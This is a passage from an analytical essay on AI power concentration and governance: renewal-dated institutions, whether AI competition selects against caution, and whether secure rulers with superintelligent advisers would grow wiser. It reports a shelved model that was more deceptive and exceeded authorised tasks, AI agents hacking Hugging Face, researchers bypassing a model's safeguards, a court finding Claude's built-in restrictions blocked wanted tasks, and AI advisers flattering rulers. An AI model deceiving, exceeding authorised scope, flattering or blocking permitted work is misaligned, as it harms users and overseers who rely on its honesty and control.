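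The stakes were also fairly low. Armed forces had their own satellites, and no government's survival depended on keeping a majority in Intelsat. Members could take part in the decision without defeating one another, so the contest for power that worries critics of deferral hardly arose. The governments that negotiated the permanent agreements were largely the ones the founders had expected, along with newer members.

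It also helped that in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the United States could give up later influence that it expected to lose anyway. Hadshar points out that a leader who expects to pull further ahead has less reason to make this trade. If MacAskill is right that self-improving AI systems could turn a small lead into a decisive one, the strongest developer might sign an interim agreement and find four years later that it no longer needed the other signatories.

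Intelsat's deferral succeeded in the sense that the choice came due roughly on schedule and the expected people made it. Their solution lasted 28 years, until members privatised the organisation in 2001, after the Cold War ended and under pressure from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables.

### Institutions with a renewal date

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill generalises from Intelsat to propose that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period unless people reauthorise them. The period could be 20 years, for example, or it could depend on how much computation had taken place, so that the deadline would come sooner if AI sped everything up. MacAskill recommends this especially where people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on what rights to give AI systems and how to use resources in space. Jefferson made a similar argument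 in a letter to Madison, writing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a more detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, also tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

The effect of a renewal date depends on what happens if nobody agrees. Suppose the present arrangement is worth 60 to its strongest member, a fairer one 45, and a collapse 10. If the arrangement continues until everyone accepts a change, as the UN Charter does, the strongest member refuses reform and keeps its 60. If the arrangement lapses instead, that member has to choose between 45 and 10, and agrees to the reform. The deadline has no such effect on a member that could get 60 on its own after a collapse. It can also let a member that would lose little from a collapse demand concessions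 from everyone else.

The English Parliament began using this kind of leverage in 1689. The law that let officers discipline a standing army in peacetime lasted only about a year at a time, so the monarch had to keep asking Parliament for a new one. British governments still need Parliament to renew the law on the armed forces regularly.

The expiry date in Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 did not stop Hitler. The act let the cabinet make laws without parliament for four years. Within months, Hitler had banned every other party. A parliament of Nazi deputies and their guests extended the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The English deadline worked because Parliament could refuse to renew, which nobody in Germany's parliament could do by 1937.

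### How much the person in power matters

A single case, such as Lenin in 1917, can't show how much depends on the person in charge, because we can't observe what would have happened without him. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. Such deaths rarely have anything to do with the state of the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely reason. They found that growth did change, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints.

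A later study by Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol extended the data back to 1875 and found that growth fell particularly sharply after the unplanned departure of an educated leader. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer point out two weaknesses in this kind of evidence: researchers infer a leader's quality from growth, which has many other causes, and successors aren't chosen at random even when the leader's death is random.

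Hereditary monarchy comes closer to an experiment, because rulers inherited the job whatever their ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer collected data on 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They started with ability ratings that the historian Frederick Adams Woods had drawn from reference books and national histories. Woods might have rated kings as clever because their countries did well, so Ottinger and Voigtländer also used inbreeding, which tends to lower ability. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing the harm it did. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was as inbred as a child of siblings, and about half of that inbreeding came from earlier marriages between relatives.

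When a monarch was one standard deviation more able, territory grew by 16% and urban population by 14% over the reign. A monarch who was one standard deviation more inbred lost 5% of territory and 4% of urban population. Together, these figures imply that one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered ability by about 0.3 standard deviations. The results hold when Ottinger and Voigtländer use only their own ratings. Woods's prejudices also favored the opposite result, since he expected marriages within successful dynasties to produce better rulers.

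But monarchs' ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited their power. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that stronger parliaments may have protected northern European states from the effects of inbreeding. This part of the evidence is less secure because states with strong parliaments also differed in other ways. Still, it agrees with the studies of modern leaders, which rely on quite different events.

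The outcomes also capture only part of what matters for deferral. The study measures how a ruler's knowledge and reasoning benefited that ruler's state, but not the ruler's concern for outsiders. More able monarchs improved finances and public order and fought fewer foreign wars, but they also won more of their battles, and one state's new territory is usually another's loss. Many of these monarchs were incompetent, so avoiding a contest for power didn't guarantee good rulers.

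Constraints work like insurance if they weaken the effect of good rulers as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, a wise later decider produced an outcome worth 90 and a self-serving one produced 20. Suppose a parliament or court narrows these to 70 and 50. Constraints then give the better result on average whenever the chance of a wise decider is below 60%. With constraints, deferring is better than making a choice worth 60 today if that chance exceeds 50%; without them, it must exceed 57%. These benefits disappear if the ruler can remove the constraint before making the choice, as the Bolsheviks did when they closed the Constituent Assembly.

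## What has happened among AI developers and governments

No one has won the contest over advanced AI yet, but people and companies have been gaining and losing influence in it since at least 2015, when OpenAI was founded. Some of these changes look like selection against caution, in which people or companies lose influence because they are cautious, and others look like the opposite. It does not count as selection against caution if the same leaders become less careful.

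Recent events are a very small sample for judging whether competition in AI selects strongly against caution. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in AI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Suppose someone starts with even odds that competition selects strongly against caution, then sees six events that are each twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. If the events were independent, the odds would rise to 64 to 1. But the events of these years involve the same few companies, the same investment boom and often the same people. If they amount to only two independent observations, the odds are 4 to 1, and two equally strong observations on the other side would bring them back to even.

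What AI company leaders say about safety is very weak evidence of whether they care about it, because a leader who doesn't care also gains by claiming to. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, briefed the UN Security Council on AI incidents in the autumn of 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave very similar speeches there but have not acted as if they believe what they said. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of values than speeches, though they can have selfish motives too.

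### Who would control OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, partly because they worried about who else might control advanced AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly keep developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through a later lawsuit and by OpenAI.

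By September 2017 the founders also distrusted each other as they decided who should run OpenAI and whether it should seek profits. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations showed that he did. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI's purpose included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", according to Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*.

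Altman became OpenAI's chief executive. Musk left its board in 2018 and later founded xAI, now part of SpaceX. So both men whose motives their colleagues questioned went on to run large AI developers. Of the two who raised the questions, Brockman stayed at OpenAI and Sutskever left in 2024. A contest that favoured people with a strong wish for control could produce this pattern, but with only four people involved, so could many other things. They were also bargaining over jobs when they wrote these emails, so they may have described each other less fairly than they otherwise would.

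OpenAI gives a different reason for seeking profits. In early 2017 its founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and in July Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI might ultimately cost less than $10 billion. A charity would have struggled to raise even that. If this account is right, the contest favoured people who could raise enormous sums, and a generous founder who was equally good at raising money could have done just as well. But investors expect something in return, so taking their money gives a founder new incentives.

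In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Sutskever, one of the three, left the company the following May, as did Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling superintelligence with him. Leike complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety.

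Caution may not have been the issue, though the outcome looks like a defeat for it. A law firm that investigated for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The old board also explained itself badly, and employees who were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion had a financial reason to want Altman back. The episode is better evidence about who could remove him. The board had the legal power to do so, but employees and investors turned out to be his winning coalition. A plan that relies on a board to restrain a later decider therefore also depends on who would obey the board.

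In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, which seeks profits but has a stated public mission. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors and about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. The restructuring also ended the caps on investors' returns, which had started at 100 times the original investment. The caps resembled a windfall clause, because profits above them would have gone to the non-profit. OpenAI and its investors renegotiated them before the non-profit had received anything from them. The innocent explanation is again the cost of computing, which investors were unwilling to fund on the old terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and won conditions on safety and oversight.

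### Promises to pause

Several senior OpenAI employees had left by 2021 to found Anthropic, largely because they worried about safety. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

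Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In a passage quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), it now argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and some external review.

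Much the same people ran Anthropic in 2023 and 2026, so this is evidence of pressure rather than selection. Their argument is also reasonable, since in the race models, slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. But a promise to pause would matter precisely when competition is intense. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

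A kinder explanation is that Anthropic learned from experience. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that more than two years with the policy had taught it a lot about the policy's shortcomings. Being willing to change one's mind is part of wisdom, but outsiders can't easily tell it from giving in. One possible test is whether the company ever changes its mind in ways that go against its commercial interests.

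OpenAI had reserved a similar option in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company's promise depends on its rivals' conduct, the least careful serious competitor can set the standard for all of them. This can happen even if no one loses a job and no company loses its competitive position.

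### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it was defending another commitment, to two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department, to discuss them. Claude had at first been the only AI model available on the department's classified networks, according to the Miami Herald. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

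In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits.

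Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Other companies took the work. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman started his own talks with the department the day after Hegseth met Amodei. He urged officials not to apply the label and said that OpenAI also opposed the two uses, but he announced a contract hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May, eight companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

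OpenAI may not have given up much. It said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that its agreement protected the same limits by other means, such as control over its own safety systems and a role for OpenAI staff with security clearances. But a government official said the terms came from "all lawful use", the standard xAI had accepted, according to Reason (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI conceded. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complains that the department has released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts.

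This is the most direct evidence in the record of selection against caution. A buyer with several suppliers excluded the company that insisted on limits in its contract and hired others, without having to change anyone's values. It could do the same to any other company that raised similar objections.

Two courts have disagreed about why the department acted. In August the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge noted that officials kept negotiating with the company right after the ban, which made little sense if they thought it might sabotage its models. If the district court is right, a company that kept the same limits but stayed quiet might have lost the contract but avoided the wider punishment.

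In September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department in a parallel case under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found ample support for treating Claude as a security risk, because its built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

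The government's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because an elected president answers to voters for how the armed forces use AI and a chief executive does not. Amodei himself wrote that private companies don't make military decisions. Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford argues that the dispute reflects deeper structural problems and is more than a clash between ethics and security. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't set such limits could accept all the facts and deny that the losing side was the wiser one to decide, but they would still have to explain who protects people the government may want to monitor.

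Anthropic's refusal was expensive, which makes it better evidence of the company's values than a speech would be. But the refusal may also have helped Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Amodei's position, and Anthropic benefits from their respect because it competes to hire such engineers.

### When worried staff leave

Selection can also happen inside a company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with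 our lives'*). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture broken, according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many people who stay want to do what is right but feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. On 8 October, Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave, but acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

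A modest difference in how often people leave can substantially change the makeup of a workforce. Suppose 30% of a company's staff put safety first, and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 30% of new recruits also put safety first and the company stays the same size, the share of staff who put safety first gradually falls to about 18%. If appeals like Bengio's also discourage applicants, so that only 15% of recruits put safety first, it falls to about 8%. Leading AI companies have been growing quickly, so recruitment matters more than departures.

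Nobody outside the companies knows how many cautious employees leave and how many join or stay. Resignations make the news, while decisions to join or stay usually do not. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and still works there. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June, Anthropic moved enough staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against the model's misuse. A company can therefore lose some of its most worried employees while assigning more people to safety.

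Departures would also matter less if safety staff had little influence. Bengio thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. If so, the companies are losing people who warn about risks more than people who slow development. His argument may still be right, but Bengio has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers.

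People who leave can also keep some influence. Benton was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because he thinks companies won't restrain themselves while the public can't see what they are doing. Such moves may make a company less cautious and the institutions around it more cautious. Those institutions' influence depends on how much access the company gives them.

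The people who remain may change as well. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. These accounts suggest that a job can shape beliefs about danger, but they come from people who changed their minds, and those who stayed might describe the same years differently.

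### Caution among the leaders

Anthropic's success is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition simply selects for careless developers. The Pentagon, a large customer, rejected the company over its limits. Three months after that dispute, in May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The disputed contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.02% of that valuation.

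Founders who worried about the dangers of AI also started the other two leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was calling AI the greatest risk of the century by 2011. If concern about safety were a serious handicap, it would be strange for all three leading companies to have started this way. But the concern may not have helped them get ahead. Their founders may have both feared AI and started building it before others did because they believed early on that it would become extremely powerful.

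Each of these founders also had a reason to enter the race. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop the technology first, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI to be careful enough. Bengio notes that each American company now claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. A race can therefore attract well-intentioned people and still become more dangerous as more of them join.

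Companies have sometimes held back. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Giving up a finished model is expensive, so this is much better evidence of restraint than a promise. But customers don't want a deceptive model either, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A lab much further behind its competitors might have released GPT-6.1 Astra.

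Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Inviting evaluators in would be risky for a company that planned to do something its own staff would object to. But both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily at a time of growing public alarm, perhaps hoping to avoid stricter rules, and they could end them when competition intensifies, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

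Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on AI capability in November, as Constantin reported for The Next Web, but OpenAI has given up nothing so far by proposing them. Benton points out that companies could currently face antitrust claims if they restrained themselves together, so a company can propose a joint limit without much risk of having to keep it soon. Limits could also protect whoever is ahead when they take effect. Companies also have reason to disagree about how to measure capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, which is a small step towards an agreement.

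### Governments as selectors

Governments can decide which developers succeed by buying their products, as the Pentagon did, or by controlling what they release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. According to its text, the order is not intended to create a licensing system.

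Technology leaders had already influenced these terms. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and others. The publicly stated objection was that a review would slow American companies in the race with China. So companies help write the policy that the government uses to choose among them. The order's voluntary design could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

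Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

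Officials blamed the export controls on Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denies this and says officials asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving details. If the officials are right, the government was punishing carelessness, which would favour cautious developers.

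But the same government had punished the same company in February for restricting its models too much, so caution can't explain both decisions. The administration's desire for deference would explain them better, because in each case Anthropic had refused a request or seemed slow to act on one. Or different departments may have had different security concerns and each judged its own case honestly. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

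Other developers soon had reason to cooperate. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to the practice as a long-term default, and the government approved a wide release in July. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing power. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult if investors expected the government to switch off its products at will.

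Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Officials could use a licensing system like this to hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or to give a political party early access to a powerful model. Conner offers no evidence that they have done either. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules. Under such a policy, a company gains more from good relations with officials than from meeting any published safety standard.

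Controlling releases gives a government only limited power to choose who wins. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a developer can keep building its next product while the current one is off the market. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems, or see them improve themselves very rapidly, without the public ever knowing. To decide who leads, a government would need to see and control what happens inside the laboratories. Its officials would then be likely to make the deferred choices themselves, and the elections and appointments that put them in office would become part of the contest over who makes those choices.

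## Arguments about whether secure rulers would grow wiser

The officials and executives who compete over AI today all have rivals who could replace them. No ruler has yet had both a superintelligent AI adviser and power that nobody could take away, so every claim about how such a ruler would behave is extrapolation. People usually expect unchecked power to bring out the worst in a ruler. A few writers argue the opposite, and if they are right, who wins the competition matters much less.

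### The case that security improves people

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made a detailed version of this argument in 2026. Herd imagines one person in control of an obedient superintelligence, with no rivals left. The argument has five main premises.

1. Circumstances shape how people behave, and over time they shape character too.
2. Rivalry makes people worse. Power has always attracted challengers, and many monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost it.
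3. Secure power would end the rivalry. The ruler would also have no use for other people's land or labour, and could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost.
4. Most people wish others more good than ill.
5. An honest superintelligent adviser would correct the ruler's mistakes, and the ruler would have centuries to reconsider.

Herd concludes that holding power would improve most winners, contrary to its usual effect, even though the contest for it had probably made them somewhat worse than average. On this account, having to defend their power corrupted past rulers, and the corruption would fade once rulers no longer had to defend it.

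Herd uses historical examples to argue that rulers have caused suffering mostly through greed or ignorance, and much less often through cruelty. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, and nobles facing bankruptcy committed some of the worst abuses. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed. A loyal superintelligence would remove the need for serfs and detect that the promise was impossible.

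These examples are weak evidence. Herd acknowledges learning about serfdom entirely by asking AI models. Herd also thinks famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, but the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. China kept exporting grain during the famine of 1959–61, and better advice might not have stopped a government willing to do that.

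### Where the estimates come from

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single secure ruler at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. A good outcome here is one that both the beings living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of. It could include a future stuck with somebody's traditional values, as long as everyone was happy.

The figures are personal judgements. Herd guesses, from reading about malevolent personalities, that fewer than 1% of people feel more ill will than goodwill towards others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. In the earlier example, a contest had three stages, and each doubled a ruthless contender's odds. A starting share of 1% would then become 7.5%, which is within Herd's range. If each stage tripled the odds, the share would become 21%, well outside that range. Nobody has measured these odds for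 a contest over AI.

The optimistic figure is also hard to get from the premises. If the conclusion needed all five and they were independent, each would have to be about 98% likely for the conclusion to be 90% likely. Herd's fallback, given in a reply to a critic, is that a ruler's values wouldn't need to change at all, because someone with even slightly more goodwill than ill will could tell the AI to make life better for people.

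The fallback argument needs fewer premises, but its conclusion is weaker. A ruler with mild goodwill towards humans might give everyone alive a comfortable life and still never ask what digital minds are owed. Herd lists this kind of permanent moral mistake among the main risks.

### Security also removes reasons to behave well

Herd's debating partner, who writes under the name cousin_it, thinks that the less power people have compared with their ruler, the more they suffer. King Leopold II treated Belgians fairly well while his agents brutalised the Congolese, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would have no such motive. But people can also suffer because a ruler has no use for them. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and cousin_it fears that a ruler who could create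 any creatures might not keep imperfect humans.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts part of Herd's third premise. Autocrats censor and torture partly to protect their position, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to do either. Spite and fanatical ideology would remain as motives. But the same security would remove the ruler's reasons to serve other people, because the ruler could ignore their interests without repercussions whenever they were inconvenient. 80,000 Hours therefore doesn't find the optimistic argument particularly compelling.

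Both are incentive effects, and they work in opposite directions. If a ruler had no rivals or subjects to worry about, their own preferences would determine almost everything, so the traits the contest selected for would matter more than in an ordinary government. Herd's argument holds only if those preferences are good at the start or improve later.

Wealthy people in safe countries already have considerable physical security, but one commenter pointed out that they still worry about what others think of them. A secure ruler might reshape culture to win admiration. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but thought it much milder than the fear of torture, and argued that the easiest way to become popular would be to give people good lives. The ruler could also have the AI make everyone admire them. Herd doubts this would satisfy a wish for real approval, but rulers have often settled for applause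 they knew was compulsory.

### What a ruler would ask an AI adviser

A different commenter doubted that rulers would use their security to reflect, arguing that moral progress usually comes from hard work and unpleasant experiences, and that very comfortable people tend to become complacent. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask an AI for and faces difficulties only when they request them. The child would probably not grow into a wise adult, and it isn't clear that an adult in the same position would do much better.

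Herd's long timescale seems to answer this, because even a lazy ruler might eventually ask for help in becoming wiser. Suppose the chance of such a request is 1 in 10,000 each day. Over a century, the chance that the ruler makes it at least once is 97%. But the ruler might first make some other request that closes off the possibility, such as a change to their own mind that removes all doubt. If the daily chance of that is 3 in 10,000, the ruler asks for wisdom first only 25% of the time, however long they live. With daily chances of ε for the helpful request and δ for the one that closes it off, the general formula is approximately

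ε / (ε + δ).

Herd thinks rulers would rarely bind themselves in this way because they would be giving up freedom. That is plausible for a deliberate decision to stop thinking, but less plausible for a decision that looks like an improvement at the time.

The adviser might also not be honest. Herd expects a superintelligent AI to flatter rulers only if they ask for it, and thinks few people strong enough to seize power would make such a shameful request. cousin_it replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude as a sign of what they will want from AI. Herd concedes elsewhere that leaders tend to double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that the same habits would lead some to ask for flattery.

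Even an honest adviser would have to choose what to bring up. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions in a ruler's views might lead the ruler towards a tidy moral theory. Another could say, just as truthfully, that the ruler would be happier studying Confucianism or Christianity. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, describes a related problem with predictions. Someone told they will grow cynical might do so, but might grow generous if told that instead. Either prediction would come true if made, so an adviser who picks one is also choosing how the person changes.

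Whoever trained the adviser would therefore have some influence over the ruler, possibly without either of them noticing. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is a tentative first attempt to describe how AI should advise people on such choices. It suggests that the AI should sometimes point out an ethical consideration the person has missed, without pressing it, and found that leading models did this too rarely.

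Torges also separates two things people call reflection. One is learning facts, which AI could speed up enormously. The other is coming to value different things, which takes experience and practice and happens at a human pace. If an AI tells a vengeful ruler that a wiser version of them would forgive their enemies, the ruler still wants revenge. An adviser could have corrected Khrushchev's mistake about meat in an afternoon, but might need decades to change a ruler's mind about whose suffering matters, and would succeed only if the ruler kept taking part.

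### Which premises have been tested

In an experimental AI race, people took more risks when they fell behind, which supports Herd's second premise, that rivalry makes people behave worse. The fourth premise is harder to reconcile with the Swiss experiment, in which leaders chosen by lot had no rivals and nothing to fear from their followers, who were anonymous. Most of the leaders with the widest powers still took money from their followers.

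But those Swiss leaders could only become richer by taking from others. In Herd's scenario the ruler already has everything, so taking more would gain them almost nothing. The experiment tested security without abundance. It also took minutes, while Herd's first premise is about change over decades.

Billionaires come closer to abundance. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. In rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a noticeably larger share than others.

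Herd and the critics can both use this figure. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so a ruler who gave away 6% of it would give away at least 6 billion stars, nearly one for each person alive. That would be enormous wealth by present standards, but the ruler would still control the other 94%. Billionaires compete with each other and can lose their fortunes, so they aren't secure in Herd's sense.

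The fifth premise is still untested, because nobody has lived for centuries or had an honest adviser far more intelligent than any human. Researchers could test a small part of it now by offering executives and officials a choice between a frank AI adviser and a flattering one, and checking which they still use a year later. The combined effect of total security, unlimited wealth and a very long life will stay unknown unless somebody acquires all three.

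### Whether reflection leads to agreement

If almost everyone who reflected honestly for a very long time reached the same conclusions, it would matter less which of them ruled. Herd expects most people to end up wanting others to be free and happy while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts were more optimistic still, and thought that even a dictator would work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with these readers for several reasons.

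People today agree on a lot because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement could break down once people have plenty of all three and start to pursue what they value for its own sake. A life designed to maximize pleasure might become uniform bliss, which would seem empty to someone who thinks a good life means achieving one's aims.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than two metres from each other after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

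Past moral progress is weak evidence that secure rulers would grow wiser, because many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, because their makers could design them never to complain.

The argument that reflection may not lead rulers to the same values applies whether or not morality is objective. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them, or even learn them. If there are no such facts, there is no single set of values that people who start with different feelings and reflect in different ways would all reach. Even two people who both want to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which kinds of minds and experiences contain the most.

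Many people also don't want this kind of advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A ruler could do the same with a superintelligence and get brilliant help with a project that nobody else wanted.

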